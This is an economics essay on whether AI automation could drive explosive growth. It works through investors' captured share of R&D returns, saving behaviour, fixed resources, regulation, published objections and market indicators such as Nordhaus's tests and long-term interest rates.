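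To estimate what share of the total return on R&D investors capture, researchers need to measure the private and total returns from the same data. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) does this for listed US companies over three decades. A company gains when firms with similar patents do more research, because it can learn from them, and loses when firms with similar products do more research. The study estimates that additional R&D has a total return of 58% and a return to the company itself of 14%, so investors capture about 24% of the total. An earlier study with the same approach, which Jones and Summers cite, found returns of 55% and 21%, so investors captured about 38%. Both studies leave out benefits to anyone beyond the companies in the data, so the true shares may be lower.

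The table shows how these shares change Hanson's numbers. Each total return is the market return (5% in 1995, 33% for 30% growth per person) divided by the captured share.

| Captured share (i) | Total return in 1995 | Total return for 30% growth | Savings for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 33% | 95% |
| 50% (Hanson's guess) | 10% | 66% | 48% |
| 38% | 13% | 86% | 36% |
| 24% | 21% | 137% | 23% |
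| 10% | 50% | 330% | 10% |

The required total return is 6.6 times the 1995 figure in every row, so a low captured share doesn't make explosive growth harder to reach from where we are. If investors capture only a tenth of the return, the marginal project must return 330% in total, enough to repay its cost to society in under four months. But with the same share in 1995, the marginal project must already have returned 50%, because investors were earning 5%. A fall in the share would make explosive growth harder to reach. If investors captured half of the return before AI and only a tenth afterwards, the total return would have to rise 33-fold, from 10% to 330%.

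The last column partly offsets this. When investors capture a tenth, only about a tenth of the world's capital has to go into making more capital, so they can skip the projects much lower on the list, where returns are worse.

The estimates of 24% and 38% apply to R&D, while i is an average over all investment. A baker who buys an oven keeps most of what the oven earns, and the owner of a robot that builds robots might too. An expansion based mainly on robot factories could therefore explode with a total return not far above 33%, but people would have to save enormous amounts. An expansion based mainly on research would need less saving but much higher total returns.

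### When investors gain at other people's expense

The captured share can also be above 1, as with overfishing. Suppose a manufacturer spends $10 million on a process that makes its machines slightly cheaper than its rivals'. It takes over the market and earns another $4 million a year, of which $3 million used to be its rivals' profit. Its investors earn 40%, but the economy gains only 10%, so the captured share is 4. If most investment were like this, growth would stay slow despite high private returns.

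Lucking and colleagues call this an "arms race" and find that R&D in general isn't one, because companies gain more by learning from each other than they lose by competing. That average result may not apply to AI companies that spend billions competing for the same customers.

AI investment could also harm people who have no stake in it. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These risks may be a good reason to restrict the investment. But the danger alone would not keep growth slow, because a disaster reduces output only if it happens.

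### Could people refuse to save?

In the earlier example of machines that build machines, people saved 40% of output, and the return on a machine was 90% a year after wear. Rearranging Hanson's equation for savers gives the growth in consumption that households would choose at any return:

g = (r − p) / a

If a is 1 and p is 3%, they would want their consumption to grow by 87% a year, which would require saving 97% of output. If a is 3, they would choose 29% growth and save 39%. So even a 90% return doesn't quite produce explosive growth if people lose interest in extra consumption quickly enough as they get richer.

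Economists can't say in general whether higher returns make people save more. Saving becomes more rewarding, but people also expect to be richer and feel less need to save. Trammell and Korinek add that automation moves income from workers to owners of capital, who currently save more. But some models assume that retirees own most of the capital and spend it quickly.

Trammell and Korinek nevertheless show that saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating if machines keep getting better at building machines. The return on capital then rises without limit, and with any fixed value of a, the growth that savers choose must rise with it. If the return starts at 15% and increases by 5% of its value each year, then with a at 1, growth starts at 12% and reaches 30% after 16 years. With a at 4, growth starts at 3% and takes 43 years to reach 30%. In this model, reluctant savers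 can delay explosive growth by decades but can't prevent it.

The exception is that a might rise as people get richer. To hold growth at 3% in the second case, a would have to rise from 4 to 40 over those 43 years, while people became only about three and a half times as rich. By then, consuming 1% more would make an extra dollar worth about a third less to them. Nearly everyone's a would have to rise like this, because the few people whose a didn't would keep reinvesting and come to own most of the capital. This seems a weak objection to explosive growth, unless governments tax the returns so heavily that saving stops being worthwhile.

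### Does faster innovation destroy its own profits?

An innovator earns extra profits only until a rival makes something better, a process economists call creative destruction. If innovations came faster and faster, each would be profitable for a shorter time, and eventually nobody would pay to develop the next one. Trammell and Korinek point out that many models of creative destruction already assume that research needs equipment but no people. Growth in these models is still steady, so automating research would not speed it up.

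In a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, partial automation slows growth. Each innovation goes through two stages, and AI speeds up only one of them. The results of the other stage become obsolete sooner, so companies invest less in it.

A simple calculation shows how strict the limit is. Suppose that each innovation improves a product by 10% and earns a steady profit until a rival replaces it, which could happen at any time. The innovator breaks even if

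yearly profit / development cost = replacements per year + r

For 2% growth, rivals have to replace the product with a better version about every five years. If the market return is 5%, the yearly profit must be 25% of the development cost, with 20% to cover replacement and 5% to match the market return. For 30% growth, a better version has to appear about every four months and the market return is 33%, so the yearly profit must be 333% of the development cost.

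Creative destruction therefore prevents explosive growth only if the ratio of profits to development costs can't rise about 13-fold. Automated research might raise it that much by cutting development costs by more than 90%. Growth stays steady in the models because they assume development costs rise in step with profits. Whether AI would break that link depends on how fast ideas get harder to find, a rate that the models assume rather than measure.

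Even if technology could improve only at a fixed rate, automating production as well would keep growth accelerating. In Trammell and Korinek's model of full automation, the growth rate rises by the same percentage each year as technology does. The acceleration could be slow. If technology improves by 2% a year, growth would take 55 years to rise from 10% to 30% a year.

Governments can also pay for research that companies would not. Jones and Summers cite a study in which an extra $10 million of public money for US medical research led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, about half of them for diseases the money wasn't meant for.

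The AI industry is a good place to look for this effect because its products become obsolete quickly. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. The price of processing a given amount of text at the same quality has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. Models that anyone can download trail the leading models by only about four months.

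Investment has soared despite short product lives, partly because the market has grown so fast that a model can earn a lot in six months. It also helps that Anthropic often replaces its own models, and so keeps the customers. If growth in demand slowed, investors could find the same product lives much less attractive. The falling prices suggest that users get a large and growing part of the benefit, and so that the captured share is low.

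### What AI companies earned and spent in 2026

Anthropic has published detailed accounts because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. The 2025 figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), and the 2026 figures come from the Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
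|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | $4.6 billion | −$8 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

The latest loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without it, the company would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* attributes $94 billion of that to an accounting adjustment.

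Computing cost Anthropic about $1.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, its computing and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which puts them at roughly $19 billion, or 57 cents per dollar of revenue. The average return on its computing has improved.

The best evidence on the return on additional computing is a purchase described in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Customers wanted more than Anthropic's computers could supply, so the company bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price than it pays under long-term contracts. It evidently valued extra computers at well above their usual price. But it may have wanted mainly to keep customers from leaving, and the purchase reduced its profits.

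Anthropic has also committed to spending $895 billion, almost all of it on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the latest rate, though only $70 billion is due within a year. These commitments look more like the races Hanson described, where firms invest early because a rival will take the opportunity if they wait. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting", as Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its expansion.

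The satellite example doesn't exactly match Anthropic's situation. The winning firm in that example built its network long before the network was at its most profitable, whereas Anthropic already has more customers than it can serve. If a race had eliminated all the extra profit, AI investors as a group would earn only an ordinary return. We can't judge whether they do from Anthropic's success alone, because the average must also include the companies that fail.

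Other companies are borrowing heavily too. The Bank of England's November report estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as last year, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that these companies' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion.

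This spending shows what companies and lenders expect, and they could be wrong. The Bank of England calls share prices "stretched" on some measures and very dependent on AI profits matching forecasts (The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, rent computers to it and resell its models.

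Even very profitable AI projects would meet Hanson's condition on the marginal project only if they drew capital away from other businesses, such as bakeries and warehouses. In July the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found little evidence that AI companies were making it harder for others to borrow. By November the Bank thought AI companies' borrowing might be large enough to push up real interest rates around the world. Hanson's model predicts a change in that direction, but the market return would have to rise by 28 percentage points.

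The amounts are still small on that scale. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cites industry estimates of more than $5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending over five years, which is about $1 trillion a year, or roughly 1% of world output. For now, investors seem to be competing for a few very valuable projects near the top of the list, which Hanson's model also allows in the slow mode. The evidence for explosive growth would be stronger if AI absorbed ten or twenty times as much capital and the last data centre still earned as high a return as the first.

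## Could materials, energy, rules or slow adoption stop it?

Even investors with unlimited money would need copper, electricity, building sites and permits. Everyone agrees that such obstacles slow growth, but people disagree about whether any of them could keep it below 30% a year. We can work out roughly how strong most of them would have to be to do so.

### Inputs that no one can make more of

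Suppose that machines can do all human work but production still needs land, which stands here for every fixed factor. Trammell and Korinek describe this economy with a version of the bakery equation. If land receives 5% of income, it becomes

Y = A × K^0.95 × W^0.05

K now includes robots as well as other capital, and W is the amount of land. Capital grows as fast as output in the long run, because people buy it with a steady fraction of what they produce. Land doesn't grow at all. If output grows at rate g and technology at rate g_A, then

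g = g_A + 0.95 × g

and so

g = g_A / 0.05

Output grows at the growth rate of technology divided by the fixed factor's share. If that share is 5% and technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 20% a year. In today's economy, inputs that people can accumulate make up only about a third of the total. With a constant workforce, the fixed share is two thirds, and the same improvement in technology produces growth of 1.5% a year.

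With land in the equation, each new machine has a little less land to work with. This offsets improvements in technology, so growth settles at a constant rate instead of rising every year. To hold that rate below 30%, fixed factors such as land would need a share of income of at least 3.8% if technology improves by 1% a year, 7.6% at 2% and 19% at 5%. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources below 5% and find that it isn't rising appreciably.

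The long-run rate is a poor guide to the next few decades, though, because land limits growth only gradually. If the number of machines rises 100-fold, output per machine falls by only 21%. Suppose people save 30% of output and a tenth of capital wears out each year. If capital still produces a third of its value each year, growth starts at 1% and takes almost 90 years to reach 10%. If robots let capital produce twice its value each year, growth starts at nearly 50%, and land takes almost 70 years to bring it below 30%. In this calculation, the economy would by then be ten billion times as large, so something else would have stopped this growth long before.

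If machines also do all the research, growth accelerates again unless the fixed factors' share of income is larger than ν, the returns to research. With ν at 0.32, that share would have to exceed 32% to prevent acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at the same threshold.

A fixed factor such as land is a more serious obstacle if it is a true complement to other inputs. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else, is below 1, land's share of income rises towards 100% as machines multiply, and output approaches a ceiling. If land's share starts at 5%, the ceiling is 20 times present output when σ is 0.5 and 3.6 times when σ is 0.3, the same as when people keep 5% of the work. Growing at 30% a year, the economy would reach the first ceiling in about eleven years and the second in about five. So growth might be explosive for a few years even with a hard limit.

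People can also find ways around such limits. In the studies that Trammell and Korinek cite, σ between energy and other inputs is often far below 1 over short periods but rises significantly over longer ones. During Britain's industrial revolution, for example, population, wages and capital all grew quickly from 1750, which should have made land scarcer and pushed rents up sharply, yet rents stayed almost flat. *Explosive growth from substitution* attributes this to coal and steam power, which replaced energy from the land. But a substitute may not appear within the few years that explosive growth would allow.

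### Energy, metals and the time it takes to build

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people use, and Trammell and Korinek put it at more than 5,000 times. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land. If resource use rose in step with output, a 100-fold expansion at 30% a year would take less than 18 years. The planet therefore has room for a decade or more of explosive growth, but these figures don't measure how fast anyone could build the power stations.

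*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) addresses that question using US government data on what each industry buys from every other. Making steel takes ore, coal and electricity, and building a power station takes steel. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which a system of industries that supply each other can reproduce itself. Binder assumes that robots costing $30,000 each can do all physical work and that technology otherwise stays as it is. The table shows the results from the longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, converted to yearly growth. Each row adds an obstacle to those above it.

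| What the calculation includes | Factories run as they do now | Factories run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free robot labour, all output reinvested | 84% | 134% |
| Cost of robots and computers | 75% | 120% |
| Twice as much equipment for mining and fuel | 67% | 101% |
| Construction and delivery delays | 57% | 80% |
| People consume part of the output | 26% | 38% |

Materials and delays slow this economy less than consumption does. Rising equipment needs alone would bring growth below 30% only if each unit of ore and fuel required 10 to 20 times as much equipment. Binder expects copper and nickel to require two or three times as much.

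Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust it. On Binder's estimates, a round-the-clock economy could grow by 65% a year on nuclear power, or 57% on solar power and batteries, before delays and consumption. Both are well below the 101% in the table, so by these estimates the table's figure is too high for an economy that has given up fossil fuels. If the table started from 65% instead, growth after delays and consumption would probably be near the 26% in the left-hand column. The solar estimate also allows only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees is too little.

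Moderate obstacles could together keep growth below 30%, even though none could do so alone. Growth would still be 20% or more, far higher than any leading economy has achieved.

Erdil and Besiroglu model delays separately, by letting investment respond gradually to saving, and conclude that the effect can be safely ignored. But their main calculation for AI workers, which assumes a saving rate of 20%, only just reached 30% growth a year, and an average delay of three years cuts that to about 19%. If growth without delays were 80% a year, the delay would have to average almost five years to bring it below 30%.

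The economy would also need time to shift from consumer goods, which it now makes in abundance, to machine tools, which it makes few of. Energy production is the slowest of the key industries to expand. If people save half of output and new equipment takes six months to come into use, Binder finds that energy production first doubles 4.3 years after full automation, or about 17% growth a year. The second doubling takes 2.3 years, or 35% growth a year. If people save 30% and new equipment takes a year, neither doubling is fast enough to count as explosive.

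Binder's tables combine many products into each industry, so they could hide a bottleneck. Readers of the series raised this concern about advanced computer chips, which depend on machines that are very hard to make. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital required, and that factories can make up for long waits by starting more production at once. The stock of Nvidia's AI chips is growing far faster than explosive growth would require, but computing capacity was still scarce enough this year that Anthropic paid extra for it.

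Davidson and Hadshar (2025) also conclude, in a rough research note called *The Industrial Explosion*, that automated factories could copy themselves about once a year. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because both assume machines that can already do every job in the supply chain.

### How slow would adoption have to be?

Companies would also have to reorganise around the machines, retrain staff and test new methods. Electrification took 70 years. Binder says generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, and expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars. But people can use a chatbot without changing how their company works, and nine out of ten executives in the survey mentioned earlier had seen no effect on productivity or employment. The International Center for Law & Economics'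 *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) points out that economic figures may be flat because AI adds little even once companies have adopted it, or because companies are still adjusting.

How long automation must take to avoid explosive growth depends on the total gain it brings. Suppose that other growth stays at 3% a year and that automation adds the same percentage each year. A tenfold gain would then have to be spread over at least 10 years, a 100-fold gain over 20 years and a 10,000-fold gain over 40 years. Erdil and Besiroglu think that full automation would come at most 30 to 40 years after AI first affects growth, so a 100-fold gain could well occur without explosive growth.

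They doubt that the gain would be so even, because when tasks are complements, the last ones automated add the most. Suppose machines take over 1% of the original tasks every year for a century and do them infinitely well, σ is 0.5, and workers move to the remaining tasks. Automation then adds about 4% a year to output halfway through the century and more than 30% in each of the last eight years.

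This result assumes that companies keep handing over the same number of tasks to machines each year. At the historical pace Jones and Tonetti estimated, machines instead take over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, which in the same example adds about 3.5% a year indefinitely. Slow adoption can therefore prevent explosive growth permanently if each remaining task is harder to hand over than the last, but it only delays it if companies keep handing over the same number each year.

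Epoch AI has added such obstacles to a larger model, *GATE* (2025), which already includes the costs of expanding computing power and other capital quickly. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) added AI developers who capture only part of the benefit, investors who are unsure how far automation can go, and workers who never change jobs. With all three, the world economy in the model still grew by 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks, and growth became explosive near full automation.

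However, the model leaves out slow adoption and the difficulty of building robots. Its standard version predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Potlogea and Ho see the gap between that figure and actual investment as some evidence that the world is investing too little, but it is at least as much a sign that the model omits something important.

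### What would rules have to do?

Governments could limit how much computing power a company uses to train a model, ban AI from certain work or restrict the data it learns from. Erdil and Besiroglu think limits on computing could work for some time, because the largest training runs need huge, visible data centres. But better algorithms let companies reach the same ability with less computing. According to two estimates, efficiency in image recognition doubles every 9 or 16 months. If those rates applied to AI generally, a limit that blocks an ability today would have to be 180 to 10,000 times stricter in ten years to keep blocking it.

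The rules would also have to cover nearly every country. If countries with 10% of world output allowed full automation and grew by 50% a year while the rest grew by 3%, world growth would pass 30% in about seven years. If those countries started with only 1% of world output, it would take about 13 years. Binder concludes that a ban would be very hard to maintain because the profits would tempt someone to break it. But a small country couldn't grow this fast without chips, machine tools and raw materials from elsewhere, so the main producers of these could slow it down by refusing to sell.

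Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI to the machinery of the industrial revolution. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines, but between the 1780s and 1840s smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and the government gave up trying to stop them. They also expect control of AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which hasn't stopped new countries from getting nuclear weapons. The nuclear comparison supports their case less than they suggest. Only nine countries have these weapons after eighty years, so even imperfect controls can keep a technology rare.

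Governments can act quickly. The United States temporarily restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of the model's hacking abilities. But to hold down growth, restrictions would have to last for decades, even as the cost of obeying them kept rising.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu's review offers three arguments for explosive growth. One is that AI workers would restore the feedback between output and new ideas. They consider this argument relatively strong, partly because the same theory fits the long record of growth. Another is their calculation that cheap AI workers could multiply fast enough to cause explosive growth even without new ideas.

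The third argument is that rapid automation could cause a temporary surge in growth. If machines did 90% of tasks infinitely well and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, were 0.5, output would rise 100-fold. They trust this argument least. If AI provided only nine times as much work as people do now, even full automation would raise output no more than tenfold. In 2023, all the computers in the world could have run at most about 100 million virtual workers.

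Against these arguments they set nine objections, and they judge how likely each is to block explosive growth once AI can do most or all human work:

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Their main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rules restrict AI | 10–33% | Countries would gain too much by allowing it |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33% | There is room for roughly 100-fold growth |
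| Automation takes many decades | 10–33% | Forty years is about the limit, and the last tasks add most |
| AI doesn't reliably do what people intend | 10–33% | People would have to keep about a quarter of all tasks |
| Statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Past errors were small and didn't all go one way |
| Research gets much harder | 1–10% | More AI workers raise output without new ideas |
| People prefer goods and services from people | 1–10% | This probably applies to only 5–10% of tasks |
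| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them made labour accumulable |
| Physical laws limit growth | 1–10% | The limits are very far away |

They also make a rough historical estimate for the second objection. Since the start of farming, growth has sped up about 30-fold and run into one new bottleneck, slow population growth. At that rate, the chance of hitting another bottleneck before growth speeds up a further tenfold is 40%. They settle on a lower figure because land and energy look plentiful.

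Given such AI, Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not (33% to 66% on their scale). If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them held would be 24% at the midpoints of the ranges, and between 9% and 57% at the extremes. Their overall figure is higher because they think the objections tend to be right or wrong together. For example, very capable AI would find ways around several bottlenecks, and its value would make governments less willing to restrict it. This is plausible, but their overall odds depend heavily on how strong the connection is, and they don't estimate that. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* summarizes the review and names regulation, slow automation and unreliable AI as the strongest objections.

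### Institutions and the meaning of GDP

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), written for the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond objects that explosive growth follows trivially from the method's assumptions. In the simplest models that the review draws on, growth through investment continues forever if doubling capital doubles output, and fades if output rises even slightly less. The arithmetic of fixed factors partly weakens this objection, since an exponent of 0.95 instead of 1 still allows growth of 20% a year. But Hammond also expects the returns to research to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough, which would remove the feedback that makes up for scarce land.

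A larger objection is that such models leave out institutions. When people move from a poor country to the United States, they immediately close at least 40% of the wage gap with Americans, although their skills haven't changed. Hammond infers that countries are rich mainly because of their technology and institutions, which a country can't accumulate the way it accumulates machines. China grew by 10% a year by adopting methods that already existed elsewhere. Hammond thinks growth of 30% a year in the leading economies would require mass violations of property rights and a different political order.

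Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that institutions may matter more than their models allow. But Hammond gives no estimate of how much growth existing institutions could handle, so the objection is consistent with a limit of either 10% or 40%. On Binder's figures, institutions wouldn't have to slow growth by much to bring it from 38% to below 30%. That could easily happen if courts and planning offices doubled construction times, or if voters insisted on consuming more of the output.

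Hammond also argues that output has value only if people want it. If owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would grow faster than consumption and profits would collapse. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output could therefore grow at 30% a year for almost nine years before demand for existing goods ran out. Countries might also keep building for military reasons long after their citizens had enough.

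Finally, Hammond questions whether GDP would still mean anything. A planet made of diamond would add little to it, because diamonds would become as cheap as sand. People who lived in virtual worlds might have everything they wanted while measured output fell. Erdil and Besiroglu had already considered a milder version of this problem, citing an estimate that counting free online content would have raised US growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. This suggests that omitting free content distorted past statistics very little, but it doesn't cover a change as large as the one Hammond describes.

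Binder avoids the problem by measuring physical output and does not convert it into GDP. Physical output and GDP could grow at very different rates if machines and buildings became as cheap as corn did. If the quantity of machines and buildings grew by 60% a year, they would add 30 percentage points to GDP growth at half of all spending, but only 6 at a tenth.

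## What would economic data show if the conditions were being met?

If machines were taking over from people as the main source of growth, some statistics should change before growth reached 30% a year. Nordhaus (2015), *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed tracking several of these statistics for the United States. The results here come from a revised draft, Nordhaus (2017). The journal version, Nordhaus (2021), still concluded that a singularity was not near. By "singularity" he means growth above 20% a year, not infinite output.

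### Nordhaus's six tests

The cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Like Hanson, Nordhaus points out that total growth can't be inferred from this decline alone, because most production needs other inputs too. The effect on growth depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between information and everything else.

Cheap information could speed up growth if people spent a rising share of their money on it. Nordhaus looked at 89 kinds of consumer spending since 1929 and found that when a good's price fell faster than others, its share tended to shrink slightly. This slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

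His main model is about production. It has two inputs, labour and information capital, and output grows at

capital share × (yearly improvement in machines + growth in their number) + labour share × growth of the workforce

Suppose the capital share is 40%, machines improve by 10% a year, their number grows by 3% a year and the workforce is constant. Output then grows by 5.2% a year. If σ is above 1, the capital share rises as machines become plentiful. At a share of 80%, the same machines would produce growth of 10.4%, and investing the extra output in more machines would raise growth again. If σ is below 1, the share shrinks and growth fades. In Nordhaus's simulation, with σ at 1.25, growth passes 20% when the capital share reaches about 80%, and it exceeds the range of the chart after about 70 years.

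He derived six tests from this:

| What should happen | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | It is close to 1 | Unclear |
| Productivity growth keeps rising | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Fails |
| The capital share rises | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Passes |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Fails |
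| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | It has, though the share of computers and similar equipment fell recently | Passes |
| Productivity soars in industries that use computers, even if statistics miss the gains in computing | No broad rise | Fails |

Nordhaus projected the trends forward for the two tests that passed, assuming the old pace would continue. The capital share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to dominate. But if the capital share rose three times as fast from its 2015 level of about 40%, it would reach 80% in less than 30 years.

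The capital share can also mislead in both directions. Nordhaus notes that housing and measurement problems may explain much of the rise in the share. Growth can also become explosive with a constant capital share in Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model, if machines take over tasks fast enough. A flat share would therefore be evidence against Nordhaus's route to explosive growth, but not against every route.

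### The Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* (2026) updates this approach with 12 indicators. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. The lab dropped σ because timely estimates are hard to make, and it dropped unmeasured productivity because nobody publishes regular figures for it.

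It dropped the ratio of capital to output for a different reason. The ratio could rise or fall. Machines might multiply before they can do enough work to raise output much, which would raise the ratio. Later, as each machine produced more, the ratio would fall. Even in Nordhaus's equations, the direction depends on how one measures capital. If a computer that is twice as fast counts as two computers, capital grows faster than output. If capital is counted by what it cost to make, it eventually grows more slowly than output.

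To rate an indicator, the lab fits a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allows for ups and downs that last several periods. It then simulates many possible paths after 2019 and compares the indicator's latest one-year average with them. An average above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one above 80% counts as mild evidence. An average in the lowest 20% counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

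The simulated paths stay around the level the old trend had reached in 2010 rather than continuing the trend, so an indicator that has been rising for decades can count as strong evidence just by continuing to rise. At the pace Nordhaus measured, for example, the capital share would have gained about 7 points between 2010 and 2026 without any acceleration.

The table gives the ratings of 1 July 2026, along with when each indicator should move and what else could raise it.

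| Indicator | Rating | When it should rise | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | With explosive growth | Recovery from a recession |
| TFP growth | Neutral | With it or slightly before | Recovery, measurement error |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | With it or slightly before | Layoffs of less productive workers |
| 10-year real interest rate | Mild | Before, if investors foresee it | Central banks, government debt |
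| Capital share | Strong | Before | Market power, housing |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Before | High profits at chip makers |
| Highest network-adjusted capital share in any industry | Neutral | Before | High commodity prices |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Before | Data centres that never pay off |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Before | Cuts to other research |
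| Software and R&D as a share of business assets | Strong | Before | A long shift away from factories |
| Growth in energy use | Neutral | With it | Cold winters, heavy industry |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly before | Electric cars, air conditioning |

Six of the twelve indicators reached at least "mild", whereas we would expect two or three to do so by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. But the lab describes both of the strong indicators as continuing their historical trends, and a boom in building data centres could explain most of the mild ones even if AI proved to be of little use. All three measures of output and productivity growth are neutral. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

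US output grew by 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026), a German market report. That is fast for the United States, but a poor quarter can easily follow a good one.

The network-adjusted capital share is the most useful addition, because it tracks whether machines can make machines. It measures the share of spending on a product that becomes income for capital, whether at the producer or at any of its suppliers. Suppose a robot costs $100. Its maker pays $30 in wages, keeps $20 as a return on its own capital and spends $50 on parts. If half of that $50 eventually goes to capital, capital receives $45 in total and the share is 45%. At 100%, no one in the supply chain would be earning wages, and machines would be making machines without human labour.

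In electronics, capital's share of income is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak earlier this century. This is fairly good evidence that self-replicating machines weren't yet important in mid-2026. A rise would be harder to interpret, because high profits also count as income for capital. Even a share of 100% wouldn't show how quickly the machines could multiply.

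### What long-term interest rates can show

If investors save less because they foresee explosive growth, as Chow and colleagues argue, long-term real interest rates could rise years before growth does.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between interest rates and growth using bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to come before faster growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. Survey forecasts of inflation in 89 countries gave similar results. But the periods overlap, so the charts contain fewer independent cases than they appear to, and none of the growth was near 30%.

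In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that low rates on 30- to 50-year bonds left two possibilities: advanced AI was far off, or markets were badly wrong. A rough calculation suggests a third. Suppose that growth per person either stays at 2% or jumps to 30% in ten years' time. In the second case, people in 30 years will be about 128 times as rich as in the first. If risk aversion (*a* in Hanson's equation) is 1, an extra dollar will then be worth less than 1% as much to them. A 30% chance of that future therefore cuts the price of a bond that pays out in 30 years by about 30%, which raises its yield by only 1.2 points:

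| Chance of explosive growth starting in ten years | Rise in the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 25% | 0.95 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.4 points |
| 100% | 16 points |

Low interest rates show that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but investors could still give it a 10% chance. The same table roughly applies to extinction, because a dollar would be worth nothing afterward.

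Actual yields have risen a lot. The 30-year real yield on US government bonds was −0.6% at the end of 2021 (Richter, 2026, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*). By 23 November 2026 it was 3.19%, and the 10-year yield was 2.78%, about a percentage point higher than a year before, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), another German market report. If investors' views of AI explained the whole rise in the 30-year yield, the chance they gave to explosive growth or extinction would have gone from zero to about two in three.

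That is hard to believe, and there are simpler explanations. Richter points out that the central bank had pushed the yield down by buying a large part of these bonds, and that the yield rose sharply when the bank stopped. He also blames inflation fears and government borrowing. In November the 10-year real yield rose by a quarter of a percentage point in four trading days. A separate report, also titled *US-Anleihen* (2026), attributes this to expectations of tighter central bank policy. The 10-year real yield was even higher in January 2000, at 4.41%, and no explosive growth followed.

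Economists disagree about which way interest rates should move. Nordhaus wrote that real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated, although output per unit of capital eventually rises without limit in his own equations. Nicholas Decker, replying to Chow and colleagues in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), argues that people might save more if AI made future goods much better. For example, someone who expected to be able to buy an extra fifty years of health in 2045 would have a good reason to save for it.

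Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields fall around AI releases, and their newer data cover 30 releases up to December 2025. The falls exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were concentrated around releases after which the forecast date for general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, moved closer. In the simplest model, the average release would have cut expected growth by about 0.05 points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. If those changes were permanent, 30 releases would have cut the yearly chance by almost 3 points, which is more than the total chance most investors can have assigned to such an outcome at the start.

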